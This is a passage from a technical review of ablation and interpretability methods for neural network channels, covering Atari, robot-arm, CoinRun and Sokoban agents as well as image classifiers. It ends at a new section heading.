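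Other evidence for redundancy in vision-based policies is indirect. In *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Norton (2026) trained agents on four Atari games with either learned or frozen random convolutional filters. In Breakout, an agent with learned filters used 51 of the 64 neurons in its first fully connected layer, but the next layer's activity amounted to about 3.6 independent patterns. (Norton computes this number with the formula for the effective number of channels N, using variances instead of drops.) Agents with frozen filters used 17 to 25 neurons and had about 10 to 17 independent patterns. Norton suggests that a network that learns its filters copies the same signal to many neurons, whereas one with random filters has to use whatever signals those filters pick up.

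Correlated neurons are not necessarily interchangeable, however, and Norton removed active neurons only as a group. In the ordinary Pong agents, all 64 neurons were active, so removing them deleted the entire layer, and the agents predictably lost every point.

In an older robot experiment, *Ablation of a Robot's Brain*, Lillian, Meyes and Meisen (2018) trained a policy to guide a metal loop along a wire from camera images, then split a late layer into ten groups of neurons and removed one group at a time. No single removal completely destroyed the policy's ability to make a given movement, which they took as a sign of robustness. But they compared outputs on only 24 fixed images and never let the damaged policy steer the loop. They also report that each removal shifted the output in the same direction for every image, as one would expect if zeroing a group mostly removed a constant offset.

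### Channels that seem to do harm

If a channel still has negative importance when retested on new targets, the result is probably not due to chance. A unit can lower the score in several ways.

A unit may compete with a more useful one. In the Space Invaders agent, removing neuron 4 or input −5 on its own raised the score. Neuron 4 represents one of the actions the intact agent chose most often, so perhaps the agent overused that action. The Shapley analysis instead identified input −4 as harmful, so even the sign of a unit's importance can depend on which other units are removed.

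A unit may also oppose a signal that is correct. Suppose an early channel adds 10 to the policy's preference for the right move, and a later unit responds by subtracting 3. Removing the later unit raises the preference from 7 to 10, so it looks harmful. Removing the early channel lowers the preference by 7 instead of 10, because the subtraction disappears too, so the early channel looks less important than it is. (If the policy always takes its preferred action, neither change will affect the score unless the choice was close.)

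Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, found many such "counterweights" in four language models that judged statements true or false. They gradually weakened and then reversed the signal from one or two key neurons and measured how the contributions of 81 later components changed. The contributions of 52 components moved against the signal, roughly in proportion to it, and those of 16 moved with it. The components were selected for their ties to words such as "true" and "false", so the ratio may not hold elsewhere. Still, the result offers a simple explanation for why networks sometimes seem to repair themselves after an ablation. Some components already oppose the signal before the ablation, and their opposition disappears when the signal is removed.

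The unit may instead compensate for another unit's error. If one channel pushes the arm 4 centimetres too far left and another pushes it 5 centimetres to the right, the arm ends up 1 centimetre too far right. Removing either channel alone increases the error, so each has positive importance. Removing both puts the arm exactly on target, so the pair has negative importance.

Finally, a unit can improve accuracy on most of the test while reducing it on the rest. In the digit classifier, removing one pair of units raised accuracy on fives by 5.16 percentage points, compared with 3.14 and 0.45 points when each was removed alone, but accuracy on other digits fell sharply. Ghorbani and Zou applied this idea to a network that classified gender from photographs and often misclassified black women. They computed each filter's Shapley value for accuracy on a balanced set of faces and removed the filters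 with the most negative values. Accuracy for black women rose from 54.7% to 81.9%, with only a small loss on the original test images. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) reports positive and negative contributions separately for each channel of an image classifier, because the two can offset each other in the net figure.

Removing several units at once can reduce performance, even if each one looked harmful when tested alone. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, computed Shapley values for the 256 "experts" (separately selectable blocks) of the language model Mixtral. Removing the lowest-ranked expert raised the model's accuracy on school mathematics slightly above the original 65%, but removing the lowest five lowered it by 4%.

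### Removing channels together

A natural first test is to remove the whole flat tail, the channels that have no effect on the score when removed one at a time. The invented 16-channel layer from the discussion of skew has twelve of these. If removing all twelve together also leaves the score unchanged, the policy doesn't need them. If the score collapses, some of them can compensate for one another. One of Norton's agents for Freeway, a game about crossing a road, had four active neurons, and removing all four changed its score only from 22.0 to 21.9. Always pressing "up" earns about 65% of the best possible score in that game, so the agent didn't need visual input, which makes these neurons irrelevant rather than redundant.

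One can locate the redundant channels by splitting the tail in half and removing each half separately. If removing only one half lowers the score, the search continues in that half. If removing either half alone leaves the score unchanged, both halves contain copies.

A cumulative removal curve tests the whole ranking of channels. The experimenter removes the top channel, then the top two, and so on, and plots the score after each step alongside the same curve for several random orders. Ghorbani and Zou did this for Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters, replacing each removed filter's output with its mean. Removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing twenty lowered it to 8%. Removing twenty random filters made no difference. Removing the filters with the highest Shapley values also harmed recognition of particular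 image classes more than removing those ranked highest by one-at-a-time importance. This is partly because the test removes filters jointly, and the Shapley value already takes joint removals into account.

The way performance falls as neurons are removed gives evidence of redundancy. Dixit and colleagues trained digit classifiers with 200 hidden neurons and removed the 40 most important. Accuracy fell to chance in networks trained with a penalty on large weights, but networks trained without the penalty still classified half of the digits correctly, presumably because their computation was spread across more neurons.

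Testing the top candidates in pairs shows whether their effects overlap. The test subtracts the two single drops from the joint drop. A positive remainder suggests redundancy (or a threshold), and a negative one suggests that both channels serve the same chain of steps or that one suppresses the other. The remainder combines four measured scores, so with 125 independent episodes per score and a success rate near 80%, its standard error is about 7 points, which is too large to detect small interactions.

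Perfect copies won't be among the top candidates, however, because each has an importance of zero. If a signal has three copies, removing any two also has no effect, and only removing all three exposes them. To find such groups, one can record all channels on frames from intact rollouts, group those whose activity is strongly correlated, and remove each group. Researchers have also removed groups of channels from a Sokoban agent, chosen by what the channels appeared to encode.

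Each group needs a comparison with random groups of the same size. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) includes this control for image classifiers. For each image, the study removed the channels that most supported the network's answer and, separately, an equally large random set, then scored how well methods for explaining the network's answers still worked. The score stayed at about 99.5% of its intact value with random channels missing, but fell to around 40% for Grad-CAM, a widely used method, with the chosen channels missing. In a policy with only 16 channels in a layer, removing a random group would probably do much more damage than it did there. The choice of replacement value also matters more for large groups. In Tanwar and Atanasova's reward models, replacement with averages pushed accuracy far below chance. At least the most striking result is therefore worth repeating with the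 other replacement value.

The number of ablated policies to evaluate rises quickly:

| Test | Formula | With 48 channels |
|---|---|---|
| Every channel alone | n | 48 |
| One cumulative curve | n | 48 |
| All pairs among the top 8 | 8 × 7/2 | 28 |
| All pairs | n(n − 1)/2 | 1,128 |
| Shapley values from 1,000 orderings | 1,000 × n | 48,000 |
| Every subset | 2ⁿ | about 280 trillion |

Testing all pairs at 125 episodes each takes 141,000 episodes. Ghorbani and Zou reduce the computation needed for Shapley values in two ways. They stop working through an ordering once the network has collapsed, because further removals change little, and they stop sampling filters that are clearly inside or outside the top 100. Each shortcut reduced the computation roughly tenfold. Large networks still need a lot of it, and Dixit and colleagues took almost nine days on one graphics processor for Mixtral's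 256 experts. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) uses a less computationally demanding method, which removes random fractions of an image classifier's components and fits one number to each component so that the sum predicts the output. A sum can't represent redundancy, but if removing a set of channels does far more damage than the fit predicts, that set is a good candidate for closer study.

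Most of these methods come from image classifiers and language models. Recent Shapley work on policies, such as *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) and *ReShap* (2026), divides credit among the features a policy observes, not among its channels. The mathematics would apply directly to channels, but every evaluation would require rollouts.

### Retraining after removal

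Some researchers retrain the network after removing units, which tests whether the remaining network can learn to do without them. If A and B are the only two channels that carry the target's position, removing both lowers performance by 60 points at first, but after a little more training a third channel might carry it. The recovery wouldn't mean that A and B had been unimportant.

VGG-19's quick recovery, mentioned earlier, is an example. Meyes and colleagues retrained only the layers after the damaged one, yet accuracy (counting an answer as correct if it was among the network's top five) recovered to within 1 percentage point of the original after removing 25% of a layer's filters, and to within 4 points after removing about 80%.

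Removing weights during training can even improve an agent. Obando-Ceron, Courville and Castro (*In value-based deep reinforcement learning, a pruned network is a good network*, 2024) trained Atari agents with networks three times the usual width and gradually removed the smallest weights between 20% and 80% of the way through training. With 95% of the weights gone, one common type of agent scored about a third higher than it did with the same network unpruned, and with 99% gone it scored about the same as the unpruned version. The agents kept learning during pruning, so the result shows how few weights are enough to learn those games. It doesn't show that a finished agent could lose 95% of its weights and still play.

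## Linking important channels to visual features

Suppose a sweep finds that one channel matters far more than the rest, and a picture of what excites it shows a red ball, which is also the target in the reaching task. This suggests, but does not prove, that the policy finds its target with a red-ball detector and that the arm missed because the experimenter removed it.

The two observations don't establish that much. The picture may not show what the channel responds to during the task. Even if it does, the later layers may not use that response, and the score may have fallen only because they depended on the channel for a constant offset.

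In the agents that Dai and colleagues trained with domain randomisation, pictures of second-layer channels for both robots resembled the red target with a blue-green surround. Pictures of first-layer channels looked more like edge detectors. But in the Jaco agents, removing first-layer channels caused the largest drops in performance, so the channels that looked most like the target were in the layer that mattered less.

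"Red ball" may also be too narrow a label. Dai and colleagues added a second object to the scene and measured how often the arm still reached the target. For Jaco agents trained with neither randomisation nor proprioception, the success rate fell from 99.5% to 72.0% with a blue ball, 28.1% with a yellow ball (yellow contains red in the camera's colour scheme) and 27.4% with a red cube. They concluded that Jaco agents trained without randomisation respond mainly to large red areas. If a channel in such an agent produced a picture of a red ball, the ball's roundness would probably mean little, since the agent hardly distinguishes a ball from a cube.

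### A picture that was almost black

Dai and colleagues made their pictures by activation maximisation, which optimises an input image so that it excites a chosen unit as much as possible. The procedure starts from random noise and repeats the same steps 20 times. It randomly rescales and shifts the image, blurs it, computes the gradient g of the channel's average activation with respect to the pixels x, and takes a small step uphill:

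x ← x + 0.1 × g/‖g‖

It then clips every pixel value to the range 0 to 1. Without the rescaling, shifting and blurring, the optimisation tends to find fine patterns that excite a filter but don't look like anything in a real frame. Dai and colleagues could not remove these patterns completely, and they warn that the finished images are unlikely to resemble anything the agent saw in training.

In the Jaco agent trained with both randomisation and proprioception, several first-layer channels looked dead in the activation maximisation pictures. One channel's picture was almost black, yet removing that channel lowered the success rate from 81% to 72%. Dai and colleagues conclude that activation maximisation can't show how important a filter is.

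On the 125 targets of the Jaco sweep, those rates are 101 and 90 successes, the same drop of eleven targets as in the earlier chance calculation. To judge whether the drop is convincing, we would need to know how many targets the ablated agent lost and how many it gained, but Dai and colleagues give only the two rates. The drop is also close to the 8 points that chance alone could produce for the worst of 48 harmless ablations.

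The paper doesn't state beside these figures whether the test used standard or noisy images. The intact score of 81% suggests noisy images, because agents with this training averaged 99.1% on standard images and 89.6% on noisy ones. On standard images, the same policy should get the same result on the same targets each time, so the main uncertainty is whether other targets would show the same drop. On noisy images, the noise itself can change which targets the arm reaches. Rerunning the intact agent on noisy images a few times would show whether a 9-point difference is unusual.

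The conclusion holds even if the drop was due to chance, because activation maximisation uses the network only up to the chosen channel. Setting all the second layer's weights for that channel to zero would leave its picture unchanged but reduce its importance to zero.

A channel isn't necessarily dead if the image optimised to excite it comes out black. Suppose a filter has 75 weights of −0.02 each and a bias of 0.3. It outputs 0.3 on a black patch and zero on a uniform patch with a brightness of 0.2 or more. The image that excites it most is black because the channel detects darkness, which could help the policy find a shadow or a dark part of the arm. Alternatively, the channel may never have responded to the starting noise, which left the optimisation with no gradient to follow. Recording the channel's output on real frames would distinguish a darkness detector from a dead channel.

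An image optimised to activate a neuron can be misleading even when the optimisation works perfectly. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) retells Ferenc Huszár's example of a neuron that responds to images of random noise but whose "optimal" image may be a plain grey square. This can happen if the neuron's activation follows the probability density of the noise, which is highest at the average image. A typical noise image with 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 independent values is about √12,288, or 111, standard deviations from that average, so the grey square does not reveal that the neuron responds to noise.

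### Do varied filters explain the skew?

Across the whole sweep, importance was more skewed in the first layer than in the second. Dai and colleagues believe this fits the greater diversity they saw among the first-layer pictures.

This is a comparison of two patterns by eye. Dai and colleagues did not measure how much the filters in a layer differ from one another, or test whether changing that diversity would change the skew. The two layers also differ in width, number of dead channels and how widely later layers use each channel, any of which could affect the drops.

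Besides varied filters, the proposed mechanism needs an assumption about what the task requires. If all 16 filters detect different things, none has a backup, and one might expect removing any of them to do some damage. That would make the drops larger without making them skewed. The drops would be skewed if the task needed only two or three of the things the filters detect.

Dai and colleagues did have a numerical measure of each filter's structure, the power spectral entropy. To compute it, one breaks the filter's pattern down into waves of different spatial frequencies, finds the share p of the total power in each, and takes

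H = −Σ p log p

A regularly striped filter has most of its power in a few frequencies and a low H, while a random filter spreads its power widely. Randomised training lowered H, especially in the first layer. However, H describes a single filter, so it doesn't measure diversity across filters. Sixteen identical striped filters would all have a low H. Plotting each channel's H against its drop would still be useful, but Dai and colleagues don't report doing this.

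A better measure of diversity is the correlation between channels' activations on recorded frames. For each channel, one could record its highest correlation with any other channel in the layer, then check whether the channels with the lowest values cause the largest drops when ablated. Because this compares channels within one layer, differences in width can't explain the result. To test whether diversity causes the skew in importance, one could train networks with and without a penalty on similar filters, then run the ablation sweep on both groups. If it does, importance should be more skewed in the penalised networks.

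Filters may be useful even without visible spatial structure. Dai and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents trained by evolutionary algorithms performed competitively with such filters.

### Featureless pictures and informative patches

Activation maximisation worked even less well on an agent for CoinRun, a platform game in which a character dodges enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin. It gave first-layer pictures comparable to those from an ordinary image classifier, but only featureless clouds of colour for deeper channels. The researchers tried stronger and weaker jitter, a penalty on extreme colours and different optimisation objectives. They also retrained the agent on a version of the game with more varied graphics, but none of these changes noticeably improved the pictures.

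They had more success with patches from real frames. They ran a few thousand frames sampled from play through the network. They then grouped the channels of a middle layer into 16 weighted combinations using non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates the activations as sums of a few recurring patterns. For each combination, they displayed the patches where it was most active. Many showed a recognisable object, such as a coin, a buzzsaw or the left end of a platform.

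They attribute the difference to how little visual ability CoinRun requires. The agent can recognise an object by a small configuration of pixels, and this shortcut works on the game's own frames but behaves unpredictably on the much wider range of images that an optimiser can produce. If they are right, a featureless picture is little evidence about whether a channel is useful, because the channel may still work well on every frame of the game.

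The researchers wrote the labels by hand, and some are ambiguous, such as "Buzzsaw obstacle or platform" and "Agent or enemy moving right". The patches that excite a combination most strongly also don't show what else excites it more weakly. In one level, the agent's estimate of its chance of success rose from 95% to 98% for one step because it mistook a yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. Each label belongs to a combination of channels, so removing one channel doesn't remove "the coin detector". The researchers later edited the network's weights to test two of their labels, which is much stronger evidence than the patches.

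### The dispute over selective units

If pictures are unreliable, one can instead measure a unit's selectivity, or how strongly its activity favours one kind of input over others. Researchers, mostly those who study image classifiers, have disagreed since 2018 about whether selective units are the important ones.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, used the index

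selectivity = (m₁ − m₂)/(m₁ + m₂)

where m₁ is the unit's average activity for its favourite class and m₂ its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 6 on cats and 2 on everything else scores 0.5. A unit that responds only to cats scores 1, and one that treats all classes alike scores 0.

Morcos and colleagues zeroed units one at a time in three networks and measured how much the loss on test images rose. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In an 11-layer network for small photographs, it was −0.428, so removing selective channels tended to do less damage. In that network, selectivity rises with depth and removing channels from early layers does more damage, which could produce a negative correlation even if selectivity had no effect. But within individual layers, the correlation was still negative in the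 early layers and disappeared in the later ones. In a 50-layer network for larger photographs, removing selective channels also did no extra damage.

Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might even be harmful, and that studying them through methods such as activation maximisation could be misleading. They added that they had measured selectivity for classes, not for simpler features such as edges or colours.

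Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, confirmed that removing selective units did no more damage to overall accuracy than removing other units, but argued that overall accuracy was the wrong measure. One channel in their network for recognising 365 kinds of places responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Those two losses lower the average over all 365 classes by only 0.1 points. Removing a channel that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

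With 365 classes, some will get worse by chance when a channel is removed. If removal changed the result on ten of each class's 200 test images, with gains and losses equally likely, the worst class would typically lose about 5 points. Losses of 23 and 50 points are far larger than that, but the smaller ones could be chance. To test whether the channels themselves are special, Zhou and colleagues also rotated the layer's activations into random combinations of channels and removed one combination at a time. This hurt the worst-affected class less than removing a real channel did.

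In the networks Zhou and colleagues studied, ablating more selective channels did more damage to the worst-affected class, but it was harder to predict which class that would be. They fitted a simple classifier to the channels of three networks and tested it on two others. Given each channel's selectivity for every class, the classifier correctly predicted the worst-affected class 38% of the time. That is far better than random guessing among 365 classes, but anyone who used the classifier to infer what a channel is for would be wrong more often than not.

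Two years later, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, objected that ablation can't show whether a network needed to learn selective units in the first place. They changed selectivity during training instead, by minimising

loss = classification error − α × average selectivity

A negative α discourages selectivity and a positive one encourages it. They trained 20 networks for each setting. In an 18-layer network, reducing average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%, while reducing it to 0.12 left accuracy near the original 51.6%. In a 20-layer network trained on an easier set of images, reducing selectivity about twentyfold lowered accuracy by only 2 points. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy in every network. At the strongest setting, the 18-layer network's accuracy fell to about 25%.

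Leavitt and Morcos checked whether the networks had kept their selectivity in combinations of units. They searched for the weighted combinations with the highest selectivity and found that selectivity had fallen in these too, except in the last two convolutional layers, where the best combinations remained about as selective as before.

These results are compatible because the studies tested different things. Leavitt and Morcos showed that networks can learn to classify images with units that are much less selective. Their experiment is closer to the other meaning of "ablation", training a network without some component, and doesn't show what an existing network relies on. Zhou and colleagues showed that existing networks do rely on some selective channels for particular classes. Similarly, a policy may depend on its red channel even if another training run would have produced a policy without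 one.

It is less clear how the selectivity results apply to robot arms. The reaching task has no classes, though one could compare targets on the left with targets on the right. The selectivity index would then miss even a channel that shows exactly where the ball is, because it averages each channel's activity over the whole grid. A channel that is 8.0 at the ball's position and zero elsewhere has the same average for a ball on either side, so its selectivity would be zero. For a policy, one has to compare activity position by position, or measure how well the grid predicts the ball's coordinates.

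First-layer channels also respond to simple features such as edges, which class selectivity captures poorly. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2018 study by Ukita, who found that removing units that strongly prefer edges of one orientation did more damage than removing units with a weak preference. Selectivity for a simple feature can therefore correlate with importance even where class selectivity doesn't.

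Zhou and colleagues' main lesson is easy to apply to control policies. An ablation sweep should record success separately for different regions of the table, and for scenes with and without a second red object.

### Finding the same unit in another network

A selective channel might also be an accident of one training run. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, looked for neurons that recur in independently trained models. They ran two language models on the same 10 million or so tokens (words or parts of words) of text and correlated the activity of every neuron in one model with that of every neuron in the other. They counted two neurons as a match only if each correlated most strongly with the other.

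In models with between about 100 million and 30 billion parameters, the number of matches grew roughly as the number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons would have about four times as many matches, so the matched share would fall by more than half. The matched neurons became more selective as the models grew, while the rest remained less selective. Vision models showed the same pattern. Untrained networks had few matches, and the number did not grow steadily with size, which rules out that larger models have more matches only because they have more neurons to choose from.

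This suggests that models trained on similar data tend to develop some of the same selective neurons. But the neurons were matched by activity, which doesn't show that the models depend on them. Testing that requires ablating the matched neurons and comparing the effect with that of ablating randomly chosen neurons from the same layers. Otherwise, if the matched neurons were concentrated in a layer where any ablation does more damage, they would look important because of their location.

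The same method could help compare sweeps of different policies, because one can match their channels by running the networks on the same recorded frames. If the most important channel in one Jaco agent has a close match in each of the other four, and removing each match does similar damage, the result applies to more than one network. Dai and colleagues' five networks per setting would be enough for a first attempt.

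### A Pong neuron that seemed to know only the score

Another way to interpret an important unit is to compare its activity with the network's outputs. Norton did this for a Pong agent whose random convolutional filters stayed fixed while the later layers learned. The agent therefore had no learned ball detector among its convolutional channels, but the filters still passed on enough information for it to play at expert level with only 3 of the 64 neurons in its first fully connected layer active. In a separate test, a linear classifier that used 1,091 of the 3,136 filter outputs predicted an expert's actions with 90.9% accuracy.

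Norton measured how well each active neuron distinguishes between moving up, moving down and staying put, using the Fisher ratio. This compares how far a neuron's average activity differs between actions with how much its activity varies within each action. Norton also correlated each neuron with the value, the network's estimate of its future reward:

| Neuron | Fisher ratio for actions | Correlation with value |
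|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0.724 | 0.513 |
| 47 | 0.801 | 0.277 |
| 54 | 0.014 | 0.516 |

Neuron 54 barely distinguishes the actions, but removing it lowered the score (the agent's points minus its opponent's) from 19.4 to 7.4. A game ends at 21 points, so if the agent still won every game, its opponent's average rose from about 1.6 points per game to about 13.6. Norton's explanation is that neuron 54 mainly encodes value, while the other two neurons mainly support the choice of action.

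That can't explain the drop, because this type of agent uses the value estimate only during training, to judge whether an action turned out better than expected. During play, the policy output alone chooses the action. Neuron 54 feeds both outputs through a second shared layer of 64 neurons, so removing the neuron must have hurt the agent by changing what reached the policy output.

The correlations don't single out neuron 54 either, because neuron 42 has practically the same correlation with value. Norton reports that a small neural network could predict the value almost perfectly from all three neurons (R² = 0.993). But if this value is the agent's own estimate, the agent computes it from the same layer, where the other 61 neurons are almost inactive. A flexible enough predictor should therefore reach an R² close to 1 whatever the three neurons individually encode.

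A neuron that doesn't distinguish actions by itself may still affect them jointly with another neuron. Suppose the right move is up when e = 1 and down when e = −1, with both equally common. Neuron A outputs d + e + 1 and neuron B outputs d, where d is an irrelevant quantity that varies evenly between 0 and 10. B has a Fisher ratio of zero because d is unrelated to the right move. A's ratio is only 0.12 because d varies much more than e does. Yet A − B − 1 equals e, so a policy that uses this formula always moves correctly. If B is set to zero, the formula gives d + e, which is positive in 90% of the frames where the agent should move down, so the agent would move up almost all the time.

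The Fisher ratio can also miss information in a single neuron, because it compares averages. A neuron that is always 5 when the agent should move down, and 0 or 10 equally often when it should move up, has the same average for both and a ratio of zero. The next layer could still tell the two cases apart. Alternatively, neuron 54 might matter only in a few frames, such as those just before the ball reaches the paddle, and these would hardly affect a ratio computed over all frames.

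Finally, neuron 54 may supply little more than a constant offset to the next layer. Replacing its output with its average would test this. If the score stayed near 19.4, the policy would not depend on the neuron's variation, and its correlation with value would be irrelevant to play. If the score fell to about 7 again, one could look for the joint effect by checking how well neurons 42 and 47 predict the intact agent's action with and without neuron 54. Norton doesn't give the score after removing neuron 42 or 47 alone, so we can't tell whether 12 points is a lot for one of only three active neurons.

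### What each kind of evidence supports

The microprocessor that Jonas and Kording studied is a useful test for all these interpretations because its design is known. They removed transistors and also plotted transistor activity against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. Some transistors had neat tuning curves, like those of neurons in a visual system, although they had no direct role in setting the brightness.

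Even if a transistor were tuned to brightness and removing it stopped Space Invaders, it would be wrong to conclude that the transistor handles brightness in the game. The red-ball inference has the same form. A picture or a tuning curve suggests what a unit responds to, and a lesion shows that the system needs the unit, but neither shows that the system needs it because of that response.

Leavitt and Morcos recommend turning such an intuition into a falsifiable prediction. For example, if a policy relies on a channel to locate the red ball, removing that channel should hurt performance most where the ball's position matters most. The table lists the claims about a channel c that each kind of evidence supports.

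| Evidence | Claim it allows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| An optimised picture shows a red ball | An image with something like a red ball excites c | Whether c responds to the ball in real frames |
| The most exciting patches from real frames show the ball | c's strongest responses in those frames are to the ball | What else excites c more weakly |
| c's activity follows the ball across many frames | c carries information about the ball | Whether later layers use that information |
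| Zeroing c lowers the score | This policy needs c under the test conditions | Whether it needs c's information or only an offset |
| Replacing c with its average also lowers the score | The policy probably uses c's variation | Which part of the variation it uses |
| Removing c hurts mainly in certain scenes, and more than removing random channels from its layer | c matters especially in those scenes | Whether the ball or something that accompanies it is responsible |
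| Other training runs produce a channel with matching activity | Training tends to produce such a channel | Whether those policies need it |
| Networks trained to be less selective do just as well | The task doesn't require such selective channels | Whether this policy depends on the ones it has |

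## Testing a specific claim about what a channel does

To follow Leavitt and Morcos's advice, an experimenter has to turn a channel's label into a prediction that could fail. Suppose the label is "buzzsaw detector" and the game is CoinRun. The test has five steps:

1. State what the agent uses the channel for. "It responds to buzzsaws" describes only the channel's activity, which an ablation can't test. "The agent uses it to avoid buzzsaws" is a claim that an ablation can refute.
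2. Predict which failures will become more common and which won't. Here, collisions with buzzsaws should rise and collisions with enemies should not.
3. Choose the controls. Removing the same number of other channels from the same layer shows how much damage any such removal does. Making the buzzsaws invisible shows how much damage complete blindness would do.
4. Ablate the channel and count the failures by cause.
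5. Do the opposite. Write activation into the channel at a place with no buzzsaw, and check whether the agent acts as if there were one.

If two channels both detect buzzsaws, ablating one may have little effect because the other still works, but the last step, writing a false buzzsaw into one of them, may still make the agent jump. Ablating a channel that supplies only a constant offset should hurt the agent's performance, but raising the channel's activation at one spot should not make the agent jump there.

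### Blinding a CoinRun agent to buzzsaws

The researchers who got only clouds of colour from activation maximisation in CoinRun had more success editing the agent's weights. They worked on the third of its five convolutional layers, which has 32 channels, so the activations at each position form a list *a* of 32 numbers. They calculated how much each activation contributed to the agent's estimate of its chance of success and summarised these contributions as a few directions *v*, each a weighted combination of channels. One direction corresponded to buzzsaws and another to enemies moving left.

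To remove a direction, they multiplied the next layer's weights by the matrix

P = I − vvᵀ/|v|²

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a list unchanged, and the second term picks out the part of the list that lies along v. The next layer therefore receives

Pa = a − (v·a/|v|²) v

The network has no skip connections and no memory, so the removed information has no other route past this point.

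If v is 1 for one channel and 0 for all the others, P sets that channel to zero and does nothing else. The directions in CoinRun were close to this, so the edit is almost the same as ablating one channel. For example, with two channels, v = (1, 0.05) and a = (5, 4), the projection gives about (−0.19, 3.74), while zeroing the first channel gives (0, 4).

The researchers ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and sorted the failures by what the agent had hit:

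| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw direction removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy direction removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original agent, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The buzzsaw edit did what the label predicts. Buzzsaw failures rose about 34-fold and no other kind rose at all. (An agent that hits a buzzsaw can't go on to hit an enemy, but with 13% of levels ending that way, this could hide only a slight increase.)

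The two edits also act as controls for each other. Each removes one direction from the same layer, but they cause different failures, so the damage isn't a general impairment that any edit to this layer would produce. Neuropsychologists call such a pair of results a double dissociation. The different failures also make a lost offset an unlikely explanation, because losing it would affect every frame and should have made all the obstacles harder to avoid.

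The enemy edit was less specific. Collisions with right-moving enemies rose from 12 levels to 97, too large a rise to be chance. That is about one extra collision with a right-moving enemy for every five with left-moving ones. The researchers point out that an enemy the agent missed while it was moving left could turn round before they met, and the collision would then count as one with a right-moving enemy. But the edited direction might also respond weakly to enemies moving right. Sorting the collisions by which way the enemy was moving a dozen frames earlier would help distinguish these explanations. Until then, "enemies, mostly those moving left" fits the data as well as the original label does.

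Making the buzzsaws invisible (last row of the table) added 31.83 points of failure compared with the original agent, while the edit added 12.39, or 39% as many. The researchers tried repeating the edit but could not raise this figure above about 50% without harming the agent's other abilities. They conclude that the agent has other ways of detecting buzzsaws. Without the invisible-buzzsaw test, the edit's 34-fold rise in failures could easily have been mistaken for complete blindness to buzzsaws.

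They did not carry out the fifth step, but the relevant mistake once occurred without intervention. While the agent was crouching against a mottled background, the network misidentified the agent's own grey-blue figure as a buzzsaw. The network's estimate of the agent's chance of success fell from 94% to 85% for one timestep. That links the buzzsaw feature to the value estimate, but not to the agent's actions, because the error was too brief to affect them. A real buzzsaw was also in view.

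These tests require a label, and some agents have few features that can be labelled. The researchers trained more agents on different numbers of levels, from 100 to 100,000, and two of the researchers judged what share of each agent's features made sense. The share averaged 20% for agents trained on 100 levels and 84% for those trained on 100,000. These judgements were subjective. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one researcher accepted 52.5% of the features and the other accepted 8.75%.

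### Clearing a plan from a Sokoban agent's memory

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tested a claim about what information channels store. Their agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it pushes four boxes onto four targets. It can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The network has three recurrent convolutional layers with 32 channels each and runs through all three layers three times before every move.

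Each of the 96 channels is a grid that corresponds to the board. After inspecting all of them, Taufeeque and colleagues classified 59 as path channels, which hold the agent's plan. For example, a high value at some square in a "box right" channel means that the agent will later push a box on that square to the right. The other 37 include channels for target locations, channels for the agent's next action, and 21 without a clear meaning.

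If the label is right, the agent should perform worse when the path channels lose what they have stored from earlier moves. Ordinary zero ablation would test something broader, because it would also remove what these channels compute from the latest frame. Taufeeque and colleagues instead set a channel's stored value to zero and let the network recompute it from a single frame. The channel then holds only what the network can compute in one step, and its values stay closer to those it had in training. One step is too short to rebuild a long plan. On one large board, the plan took about four moves to spread 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target.

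The published drops in the solve rate are 57.6% for the path channels, 10.5% for the other channels and 41.3% for a random 37 of the path channels. It is easy to read these as percentage points, but they are relative to the intact agent's solve rate. Taufeeque and colleagues describe another ablation, after which the agent solved nothing, as a 100% drop, and the intact agent doesn't solve every level. It solves 76.6% of the medium-difficulty levels, according to Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. Using that figure, the results convert as follows:

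| Channels cleared | Relative drop | Approximate drop in points | Levels still solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% | 44 | 32% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% | 8 | 69% |
| A random 37 path channels | 41.3% | 32 | 45% |

Clearing 59 channels might do more damage than clearing 37 whatever the channels contain, so the first two rows aren't a fair comparison. With the numbers equalized in the third row, clearing path channels still did about four times as much damage. Clearing the random 37, which were 63% of the path channels, did 72% as much damage as clearing all of them, so the remaining 22 evidently could not compensate for much of the loss. However, the control matches only the number of channels, not their layers or how active they are. Repeating it with several random sets would show how much the result depends on which channels are drawn.

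This experiment tests only whether a channel's memory matters, so it doesn't show that the agent hardly needs the other 37 channels. Eight of them represent the agent's next action, and the network uses them to choose every move. Removing their memory does little harm because the network computes the next action afresh each time.

### Writing a different move into the plan

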